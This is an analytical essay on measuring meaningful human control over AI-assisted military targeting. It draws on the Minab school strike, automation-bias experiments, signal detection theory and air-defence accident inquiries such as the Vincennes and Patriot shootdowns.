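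On 10 November Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said more than 13,000 targets had been struck since February, according to Radar Online's *Pete Hegseth Claims Trump 'Kicked Their Teeth In' With 'Historic Military Victory'* (2026). That is about 50 a day, so the first day was roughly 20 times as busy as average. A force that plans its staff for the average day would be most understaffed on the day it attacks the most targets.

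Admiral Brad Cooper heads Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. In an 11 March statement quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, he wrote that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI tools can cut processes that took hours or even days to seconds. The statement doesn't specify how long the person making the decision has or what he or she can see.

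### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

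The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In March, Hegseth announced an investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. By September, officials described it as almost complete. But in October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

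Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. A United Nations fact-finding mission separately reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in another strike, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The table separates these sources.

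| Statement about Minab | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The United States failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target | UN fact-finding mission | Published finding, not binding; the Pentagon declined to comment |
| The target data still classed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Officials involved in the Pentagon investigation | Anonymous |
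| Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes | People involved in the Pentagon investigation | Anonymous |
| Some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI | Officials involved in the Pentagon investigation | Anonymous; Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Officials involved in the Pentagon investigation | Anonymous |

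According to the officials, the school was already misclassified as a military base in the intelligence data that people fed into Maven. The compound had been a military site, and nobody had corrected the classification after part of it became a school. Maven then included the site among the recommended targets for the first day. None of this shows that an AI system made the original mistake.

The officials' criticism is that some of the staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. If the officials are right, the staff left out a check because they believed the software was doing it, which is a form of automation bias. After the strike, Palantir added a function that looks for such inconsistencies, according to a person familiar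 with the work. Such a check was evidently possible, but it might not have saved the school.

More time for the final review might not have saved the school if the reviewer had only the label "Revolutionary Guard facility". Satellite images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground, and a reviewer with one of these images might have recognised a school within a few minutes. One analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

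Staff cuts may have removed another chance to raise doubts about Minab. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to the anonymous officials. If it takes an hour to check who lives and works around a target, one person would need 1,000 hours to check 1,000 targets. Even the old team of ten would have needed 100 hours each, or two to three weeks' notice. But the officials also said that commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning, and it is unclear whether its review would have raised doubts about Minab.

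### Short reviews after long preparation

Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that focusing on the person in "the loop" ignores the human work that comes before. He wants the Pentagon to drop the concept and assess human control at every stage, including a system's development. His objection also applies to review times, because intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders may all have examined a planned target before it reaches the person who gives the final approval. If that person only needs to confirm that nothing has changed, 20 seconds could be enough.

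However, earlier work counts only if it is still correct. The Minab site went through a process with many stages, but its military classification dated from years before the strike. Several reviewers also add little if they all rely on the same record. If five people each spend ten minutes reading the same outdated entry, their 50 minutes amount to only one check of the target.

An inspector should therefore check who has examined a target over its whole history, when, for how long and with which sources. Suppose analysts spent 20 hours on one building three years ago, and an operator approves the strike today after 30 seconds with the old file. Another building has no earlier analysis, but its operator studies a new satellite image for 10 minutes. The first building has had about 120 times as much attention, but if both became clinics last year, only the second operator has a chance of noticing.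 The first operator could also have asked for a new image, but would have had no time to look at it at 30 seconds a target, or 120 targets an hour.

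## How often does a supervisor stop the machine when it is wrong?

Time, information and a light workload only give an operator the chance to notice an error. The catch rate is the share of wrong attacks that the operator stops, so it measures how often operators use that chance. If the purpose of human control is to prevent mistakes, the catch rate is the measure closest to that purpose.

If a system recommends 1,000 attacks and 100 of them are wrong, an operator who catches 30 per cent of the errors lets 70 wrong attacks through, while one who catches 70 per cent lets 30 through. The second operator is not necessarily better, because they may also have stopped several hundred correct attacks.

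### Sensitivity and threshold

Psychologists and engineers use *signal detection theory* to analyse how well people or machines pick out a signal from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring AI systems as this kind of task, with people searching for cues that something has gone wrong. For the supervisor of a weapon, the signal is a wrong attack. The supervisor can stop it (a hit) or allow it (a miss), and can also stop a right attack (a false alarm) or allow it.

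How often each outcome occurs depends on the operator's sensitivity and threshold. *Sensitivity* is the ability to tell wrong attacks from right ones. The *threshold* is the amount of suspicion at which the operator stops an attack. In the standard version of the theory, suspicion varies from case to case along a normal curve, with a higher average for wrong attacks than for right ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

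d′ = z(share of wrong attacks stopped) − z(share of right attacks stopped).

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. An operator with a d′ of 0 cannot tell wrong attacks from right ones. The table shows three invented operators who review the same 1,000 recommendations.

| Operator | Wrong attacks stopped | Wrong attacks allowed | Right attacks stopped | Right attacks allowed | d′ |
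|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 30 | 70 | 57 | 843 | 1.0 |
| Suspicious | 70 | 30 | 285 | 615 | 1.0 |
| Discerning | 70 | 30 | 57 | 843 | 2.1 |

The trusting and the suspicious operator are equally good at recognising errors, but the suspicious one has a lower threshold for stopping an attack. The suspicious operator stops 40 more wrong attacks but also 228 more right ones, or almost six for each extra error caught. That is worthwhile if letting a wrong attack through is at least six times as bad as stopping a right one. This may well be true of strikes on parked lorries, but for a battery that defends a city, stopping 285 out of 900 justified interceptions could lead to far more deaths than it prevents.

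A commander may be able to make a trusting operator suspicious by ordering them to be more careful, but has to provide better information, more skill or more time to make them discerning.

Given this distinction, the fuller display in the vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues looks more useful. It barely changed the students' catch rate, but they rejected fewer correct recommendations, so the averages imply that d′ rose from about 1.7 to 2.0. At that higher sensitivity, they would have caught about 81 per cent of the wrong recommendations if they had kept rejecting 14 per cent of the correct ones, as they did with the basic display. A regulator could therefore gain something from such a display if operators also lower their threshold for rejecting a recommendation.

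### Why a veto rate reveals little

An army can easily count how often its operators reject a recommendation, because the software logs every click. Suppose two operators each review the same 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and each rejects 100. The first stops 70 wrong attacks and 30 right ones, while the second rejects at random and on average stops 10 wrong attacks and 90 right ones. Both have a veto rate of 10 per cent and an agreement rate of 90 per cent, but only the first exercises meaningful control. A veto rate of zero is more informative, because it means either that the software made no errors or that the operator caught none.

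Overall accuracy can also mislead, because it counts a spared tank and a bombed school as equal mistakes. An operator who approves everything is right in 900 of the 1,000 cases, while the suspicious operator is right in only 685. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that measures of accuracy and agreement do not show whether an AI system has shifted its users' threshold. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a general tendency to accept advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person. A force that rewards its operators for accuracy alone could therefore teach them to approve.

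### Automation bias in targeting experiments

Sharkey's case against systems in which a person merely approves the computer's choice rests partly on Cummings's work on the Tomahawk missile. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, describes a test done while designing a version of the missile that operators can redirect in flight. Sixty-four engineering students used a table printed on paper to choose which missile to send to a target that had just appeared, once with the computer's advice and once without. The advice graded the available missiles from poor to best. It was wrong for half of the students because they had intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account.

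The advice made the students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate overall. Those who got wrong advice made more errors than those who got correct advice (p = 0.024). Cummings and Guerlain concede that the test does not establish cause and effect, and the extra intelligence may simply have made the problem harder. They were worried enough to leave recommendations out of the next prototype, which only listed the missiles that could reach the target. They also cite a 2001 study in which pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft did better with correct advice than with none, but worse with wrong advice.

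Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested an extreme case, in which a robot gave random advice. Participants saw eight images in about five seconds, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. The robot agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

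| Result | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Identification reversed after the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Decision to kill or spare reversed after the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot had told participants that it could be wrong, but they could not look at the marked image again and never learned which answers were correct, so they had no way to check its advice. The experiment therefore shows how people defer to advice they cannot check, and operators with live video may behave differently. Participants were also more reluctant to reverse a judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy". They were university and online volunteers, not trained personnel, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not model real targeting.

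Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, that was said to come from a human analyst or an AI system, and could switch their answer. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

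A switching rate has the same weakness as a veto rate, because it mixes people who gave up a correct answer with people who corrected a mistake. A further analysis by Horowitz and Kahn separates the two groups. Among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of such switches that were corrections rose with their background in AI, from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent. This suggests that the best-informed people were better at telling good advice from bad.

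### Do military cadets do better?

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to their 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in an estimated 8 per cent of cases, compared with 18 per cent for the civilians. These estimates cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

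Kahn and colleagues count automation bias only when someone switches answers, so the cadets' 8 per cent excludes anyone whose first answer was wrong and matched the wrong advice. In a real review, an attack approved this way would go ahead, so the 8 per cent does not imply a catch rate of 92 per cent.

The figures for the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, are harder to use. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets made this mistake in 44 per cent of all trials with AI advice, and civilians in 45 per cent. Only about half of the advice was correct, so read literally, these figures mean that both groups rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The figures probably include people who had already given the right answer and kept it, so we cannot use them to estimate how many right attacks such reviewers would stop.

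The cadets were also better at the task to begin with, identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly in practice, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this and for knowledge of AI, but the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier. One result does point to better judgement among the cadets. They switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, whereas the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

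Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 American cadets who had worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months in a realistic command exercise. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to weigh the lives of soldiers against those of civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their choice, and the proportion was almost the same for the robot and the human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study cannot give a catch rate, but the result suggests that an adviser can sway cadets on questions of value, such as how many civilian deaths a target justifies.

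Cadets have some military training but are not experienced target reviewers. None of these experiments tested people who do that job, so nobody can infer from the results what share of wrong attacks a real targeting cell would stop.

### Errors that almost never happen

In the aircraft and robot experiments, the advice was wrong about half of the time. Usable targeting software should be wrong far less often, and people often miss rare things. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of the objects they search for when those objects appear in a tenth of the pictures or fewer. It also gives miss rates of up to 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners. In an artificial baggage task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of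 bags with a threat fell from 50 to 1 per cent.

Much of this comes from a change of threshold. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets become rare, people find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. They also look at fewer objects in each image.

Some of the change is rational. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the formula for the best threshold. Applied to a weapon, it tells the operator to stop an attack when the evidence is more than β times as likely to occur with a wrong attack as with a right one, where

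β = (right attacks / wrong attacks) × (harm of stopping a right attack / harm of allowing a wrong one).

Suppose that allowing a wrong attack does nine times as much harm as stopping a right one. If 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong, β is 9 × 1/9 = 1. If only 1 per cent are wrong, β is 99 × 1/9 = 11, so the operator should demand much stronger evidence before stopping an attack. The table gives the catch rates for an operator who follows the formula perfectly.

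| Operator's sensitivity | 10% of recommendations wrong | 1% of recommendations wrong |
|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1 | 69% | 3% |
| d′ = 2 | 84% | 42% |

When errors are rare, an operator with a d′ of 1 catches almost none of them, even without being lazy or biased. Better software still reduces the number of wrong attacks that get past this operator, from about 31 in every 1,000 recommendations in the first case to about 10 in the second. But in the second case nearly all of the protection comes from the software. A more sensitive operator, perhaps one with an independent video feed, still catches 42 per cent of the errors.

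Real operators also have lapses of attention. Research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events, mostly tests people who watch for brief signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with radiology, where an image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. An operator on the loop, whose veto window closes within seconds, is more like the people in vigilance studies, while a person who approves planned strikes is more like a radiologist. Cowen and Williams blame complacency on long stable periods, monotony, fatigue and boredom. They recommend regular practice with critical events but offer no data on how well it works. Reliable software may make complacency worse, since Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review reporting that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

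Adding a second reviewer can raise the share of errors caught. If two operators each catch 30 per cent of errors independently, and either can stop an attack, together they catch 51 per cent. But they may tend to miss the same errors, which would reduce the gain. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people who all see few positive cases can make correlated errors, which a larger group does not average out.

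In one series of experiments, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms. Putting two searchers on the task did not help, and neither did forcing slower responses. This last result suggests that ARI's five-second minimum may not help either, because a person who expects no error may wait five seconds without searching any harder.

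### Measuring the person's share of a decision

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, also propose measuring how much of a decision comes from the person and how much from the machine. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human share as

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X).

Y is the machine's classification of an object, X is the operator's choice to attack or not, and H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(X) is an observer's uncertainty about the operator's choice, calculated as −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the machine's label. The share that remains, H(X|Y)/H(X), is 0 if the operator always follows the label and 1 if the label doesn't help predict the choice.

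In an invented case, software classifies 1,000 objects, 500 as targets and 500 as harmless. The operator attacks 450 of the supposed targets and 50 of the others, 500 objects in all. Without the labels, each choice is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is 1 bit. With the labels, an observer can predict the choice correctly nine times out of ten, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

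The human share is therefore 47 per cent. If the operator went against the label in only one case in a hundred on each side, the share would be 8 per cent.

Neither figure depends on whether the operator was right to depart from the label. An operator who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would have a share of 100 per cent. The model measures the operator's influence, and an inspector still needs the catch rate to know whether that influence did any good. The calculation must also include objects that the software classified as harmless. If an inspector looks only at recommended attacks, the label is always the same and cannot help predict the operator's decisions. An operator who vetoes a single attack out of 1,000 then gets a share of 100 per cent.

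Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simplified weapon whose operator makes the best possible use of the machine's advice. When the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the person, the human share fell below 20 per cent, even though the person made the final decision on every attack. The share could be the same with a human in the loop as with a human on the loop, because the model leaves out time. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading.

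An operator's values can make a difference even when the machine is more sensitive than the operator. In one calculation, the machine was three times as sensitive, and the human share was under 10 per cent when both used similar thresholds. The share rose to between 40 and 50 per cent when the thresholds differed by a factor of more than ten, which might happen if the operator was far more anxious to avoid civilian deaths than the designers had been.

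In two laboratory experiments, the model's predictions correlated strongly with people's actual share and with the share they thought they had. The exception was people who classified poorly and worked with a much better system. They relied on the system too little, so they took a larger share than was good for the result. A regulator who set a minimum human share could encourage this under-reliance.

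The model also assumes stable conditions and averages over many decisions, so an investigator cannot use it to determine how much one operator contributed to a particular strike. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) extends it to single past events.

### What reduces automation bias?

Armed forces most often promise training as the remedy. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of training from that of selection or experience. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds the benefits of training and confidence scores inconsistent across studies. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends qualification standards for users' understanding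 of a system. If Horowitz and Kahn are right about beginners, a short introductory course could increase the bias by giving operators confidence without much knowledge.

Accountability should mainly affect the threshold, because it changes the consequences of each kind of mistake for the operator. The evidence from search tasks is indirect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, though rarity had a stronger effect than reward. Operators who expect punishment for a wrong attack may stop more wrong attacks, but also many right ones. Operators whose commander complains only about escaped targets have a reason to stop fewer attacks. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, treats accountability as a problem for interface designers as well as for commanders. Douer and Meyer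 add that operators may bear legal blame for outcomes they hardly influenced.

Changes to the interface can address the bias more directly. One option is to show evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending any. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, people given this kind of support had about the same thresholds as they had without AI. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals, in which measures that made people think more analytically reduced their overreliance on AI. The effect may be smaller when the choice concerns a missile and other targets are waiting.

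*Beyond AI advice* examines a procedure in which a person judges each case without seeing the AI's recommendation, and a second person decides if the first person and the AI disagree. Suppose each person is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. Of the 100 wrong attacks in the opening example, the procedure stops 49, because both people have to recognise the error. It also stops 81 of the 900 right attacks. If any disagreement between the first person and the AI stopped the attack, without a second opinion, the procedure would stop 70 wrong attacks and 270 right ones. Adding the second person therefore lets 189 more right attacks and 21 more wrong ones go ahead, which reduces overall harm only if a wrong attack does less than nine times the harm of stopping a right one.

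## What do air-defence accidents show about these measures?

Unlike experiments on students and cadets, accident inquiries can show what a trained crew does in combat, though only for the few attacks they cover. Air-defence crews have supervised highly automated weapons since the 1980s, and investigators have reconstructed several attacks in which a crew hit the wrong aircraft.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air flight 655

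On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with about 290 people on board over the Persian Gulf. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, and was flying towards the ship. The captain, William Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and his crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded what its radar measured and most of the buttons its operators pressed. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used these recordings to reconstruct the attack. The report's figures for the time available differ widely because they cover different intervals.

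| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From radar detection to the missile's hit | 7 minutes 8 seconds |
| From the captain's first warning to his decision | About 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| The captain's final decision, as the aircraft came within ten miles | Less than 1 minute |
| From the turn of the firing key to the launch | 17 seconds |
| From the launch to the hit | 21 seconds |

A covering letter by the head of Central Command gives the time from detection to the decision as 7 minutes 5 seconds. This figure and the one in the first row cannot both be right, because 38 seconds passed between the turn of the key and the hit.

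The ship fired only because Rogers turned the key, so the system had a human in the loop, and he could have prevented the attack by doing nothing. The ship also had good data. According to the tapes, the aircraft climbed steadily to 13,500 feet at about 380 knots, and the only transponder code Aegis recorded was the one air traffic control had assigned to the airliner. But several crew members remembered an aircraft at about 7,800 feet, and some recalled it descending at about 445 knots.

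The crew made two mistakes. Soon after take-off, an operator queried the aircraft's transponder and got a reply associated with Iranian F-14s. He had set his device to the airfield's range, and it did not follow the aircraft automatically, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew never received that reply again, but key members remained convinced they were tracking an F-14.

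The second mistake concerned altitude, which the large screens in front of the captain could not show. Operators had to read it from small displays on their consoles. One petty officer kept announcing that the aircraft was descending, and the officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed this on without looking at his own display. He later told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

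Navy medical experts thought that stress had led the petty officer to distort the data to fit what he expected. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, instead points to the computer, which had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number, 4474, to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about track 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The tapes lend this some support, because one operator briefly called up track 4474 when its speed was 448 knots. Both explanations may be partly right. Ding (2024) also traces the accident to software design decisions made years before the battle.

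Rogers had permission to engage at 20 miles if the aircraft ignored warnings, but he waited more than a minute longer because his ship had detected no fighter radar. During that time he received the false reports of a descent. An officer also called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. Cox writes that the frigate's captain, David Carlson, concluded that the aircraft was an airliner because it was climbing gradually, gave off no signals typical of an F-14 and did not react when he aimed his missile radar at it. Carlson assumed that the Vincennes had better information and did not pass on his assessment.

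Measuring the target presentation rate would have missed most of the workload on the Vincennes. Few aircraft were in the area, but Captain Rogers was also directing a gun battle. After a gun jammed, the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell off the desks.

The firing procedure gave operators more to do but did not make them check the target. One operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar, without success, because the officer above him had not completed the authorisation. That officer kept getting a message to select a weapon. None of these steps required anyone to look at the target's altitude.

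The investigators found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, but that he might not have fired if he had relied only on his combat system's data. The accident is therefore a poor example of automation bias, since the system's data were largely right and the crew believed one another instead.

### Did the Patriot crew have ten seconds or a minute?

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters.

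ARI uses this accident to argue for its five-second minimum. It says the operator had less than ten seconds "from detection to kinetic contact", and cites John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who reviewed the Patriot accidents for the Army. But Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) does not give this figure. The closest passage is a general's description of the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom "followed by one minute of panic".

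The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. This figure covers only the decision, while ARI's is supposed to cover the whole period from first radar contact to the hit. According to McCarthy's *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), the battery detected the Tornado, classified it as a missile once it began its descent, queried its transponder, got no reply and then launched.

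All of this, plus the flight of the Patriot missile, would have to fit into ARI's ten seconds. An interval cannot be shorter than the decision it contains, so at least one of the figures is wrong. The British figure is more credible because the board of inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. ARI's figure may describe a shorter interval, such as the missile's flight, but its paper doesn't say so. If the crew had a minute, they had twelve times ARI's proposed minimum.

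The battery crew had little means of checking the label, however. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without any warning to the aircrew. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted identification code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The ministry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery lacked direct links to its headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself.

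The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad. They covered types from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. A longer wait would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But according to the ministry, Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

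It is unclear how much the Patriot system did by itself. It has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. The ministry writes that the crew launched the missile, while Hawley's account suggests that Patriot units were using automatic mode at the time. Sharkey's explanation, that operators had too little time to veto attacks, fits only Hawley's account.

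### How an order to get ready shot down an F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional human approval before any launch. They had batteries keep Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could select a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Later in the invasion, electromagnetic interference caused the system to display a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, wanted to prepare for an engagement and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries under him were in automatic mode and already had a target, so only the standby setting was preventing a launch, and the first launcher to become ready fired.

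There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit. This type of interceptor uses its own seeker to search for its target as it gets close, and the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot died.

In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have had only the effect the director intended. Hawley writes that the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. A test of what operators know should therefore cover the state of their own weapon. Examiners could freeze an exercise and ask operators what would happen if the launchers became ready now.

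Patriot operators can also abort a missile in flight, so the time for a veto did not end at launch. An Army board concluded that there had been enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley considers that conclusion hindsight, and doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. He does not report how many seconds they had to abort. To use that time, someone would have had to realise both that a missile was in flight and that its target did not exist.

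### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran. All 176 people on board died. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the aerospace force of the Revolutionary Guard, said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

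Iran's civil aviation investigators reported that the crew had moved their launcher and not realigned its radar, so the directions on the display were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An aircraft leaving the airport seemed to be approaching from elsewhere. The operator reported the target to his command centre, got no answer and fired without the required permission. A second missile followed within about half a minute.

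Both accounts come from the authorities of the country that shot down the airliner. If they are correct, ten seconds was too little time for the operator to discover the misalignment, and more time with the same display might not have helped much. He needed a second source of information, such as the civilian controllers who had just cleared the flight.

### What the four cases have in common

| | Iran Air 655 | Tornado | F/A-18 | Flight 752 |
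|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | About 1 minute | Unknown | 10 seconds, according to the Guard |
| What operators saw or heard | Displays of a climbing aircraft; spoken reports of a descending F-14 | The symbol for an anti-radiation missile; no transponder reply | A ballistic missile that did not exist | A target coming from the wrong direction |
| Other information | The judgement of the captain of the Sides | Second identification code; headquarters' air picture | Evidence that the Army board thought sufficient for an abort | Civilian air traffic control |
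| System's mode | The captain had to turn a key | Unclear | Automatic, with launchers on standby | The operator fired |
| Who could have stopped it | The captain or his superior, who had agreed to the engagement | The battery's crew | The tactical director or the crews | The operator |

Time alone cannot be the standard. Guaranteeing every firing crew 30 seconds would not have changed the outcome on the Vincennes or in the Tornado case, because both crews already had longer than that. The override margin was positive in both cases, since someone could have stopped the attack in time. The Tornado's aircrew died because the battery's operators had almost no information to check the computer against. On the Vincennes, the consoles showed data that contradicted the crew's identification of the aircraft, but the captain's adviser did not look at them.

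A defender of Rogers could argue that he ran out of time. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed the short decision window among the problems the captain could not control, and Rogers spent much of his 3 minutes 40 seconds on the gunboats. This is a fair defence of Rogers, but a weaker one of his adviser, who only needed to glance at the console in front of him. Because other tasks can take up an operator's time, a measure of time should count only the seconds the operator can spend on the target.

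If the crews had waited longer, the Tornado would probably have survived, and the operator in Tehran might have reached his command centre. But waiting helps only if better information arrives in the meantime, and on the Vincennes the information got worse during the extra minute.

### Training and trust

Hawley blames the Patriot accidents mainly on what the Army taught its crews to believe. In 1991 the Army used Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and was very pleased with the system. It then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Exercises had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that operator training did not cover this.

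Crews practised fixed drills until they could perform them quickly, and the Army certified them on that basis. A drill in which the computer is always right teaches operators to agree with it. The Army's board of inquiry found the system "too lethal" for crews with so little training. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even with an operator at the console.

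He had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he has some interest in being proved right. But other investigators reached similar conclusions. The British board listed training as one of the causes, and in 2004 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wanted crews to practise on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

The Army now trains crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaches them to question the computer's classifications. However, Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events departed from the script. He doubts that any amount of training would be enough, because people are poor at watching a machine for hours and then intervening within a minute.

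None of the measures of conditions would detect this problem. Two crews could have the same console, the same minute to override and the same number of targets, and one of them might still approve everything. Testers would see the difference in the crews' catch rates if they planted errors that the crews did not expect.

### Has air defence made a small human role normal?

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined failures that include all four of these shootdowns. They argue that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, and the work left to them was too complex to do well at such speed. In their view, control became meaningless in two senses: operators could no longer deliberate about an attack, and over the decades people came to expect less from what they called "control".

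The more original part of Bode and Watts's argument is that decades of practice have created an unspoken norm under which a reduced human role in targeting counts as appropriate. Nobody negotiated this norm, but it could undercut the talks on autonomous weapons because at least 89 armed forces already use air-defence systems, which most people consider unproblematic.

Some evidence for this comes from the UN debate of September 2026, where Singapore used the example of an air-defence system to argue against a duty to be able to intervene. Hawley's experience also fits. American air defences have long had to operate under "positive human control", but nobody clearly defined the term, and he found that officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the console was enough to satisfy it.

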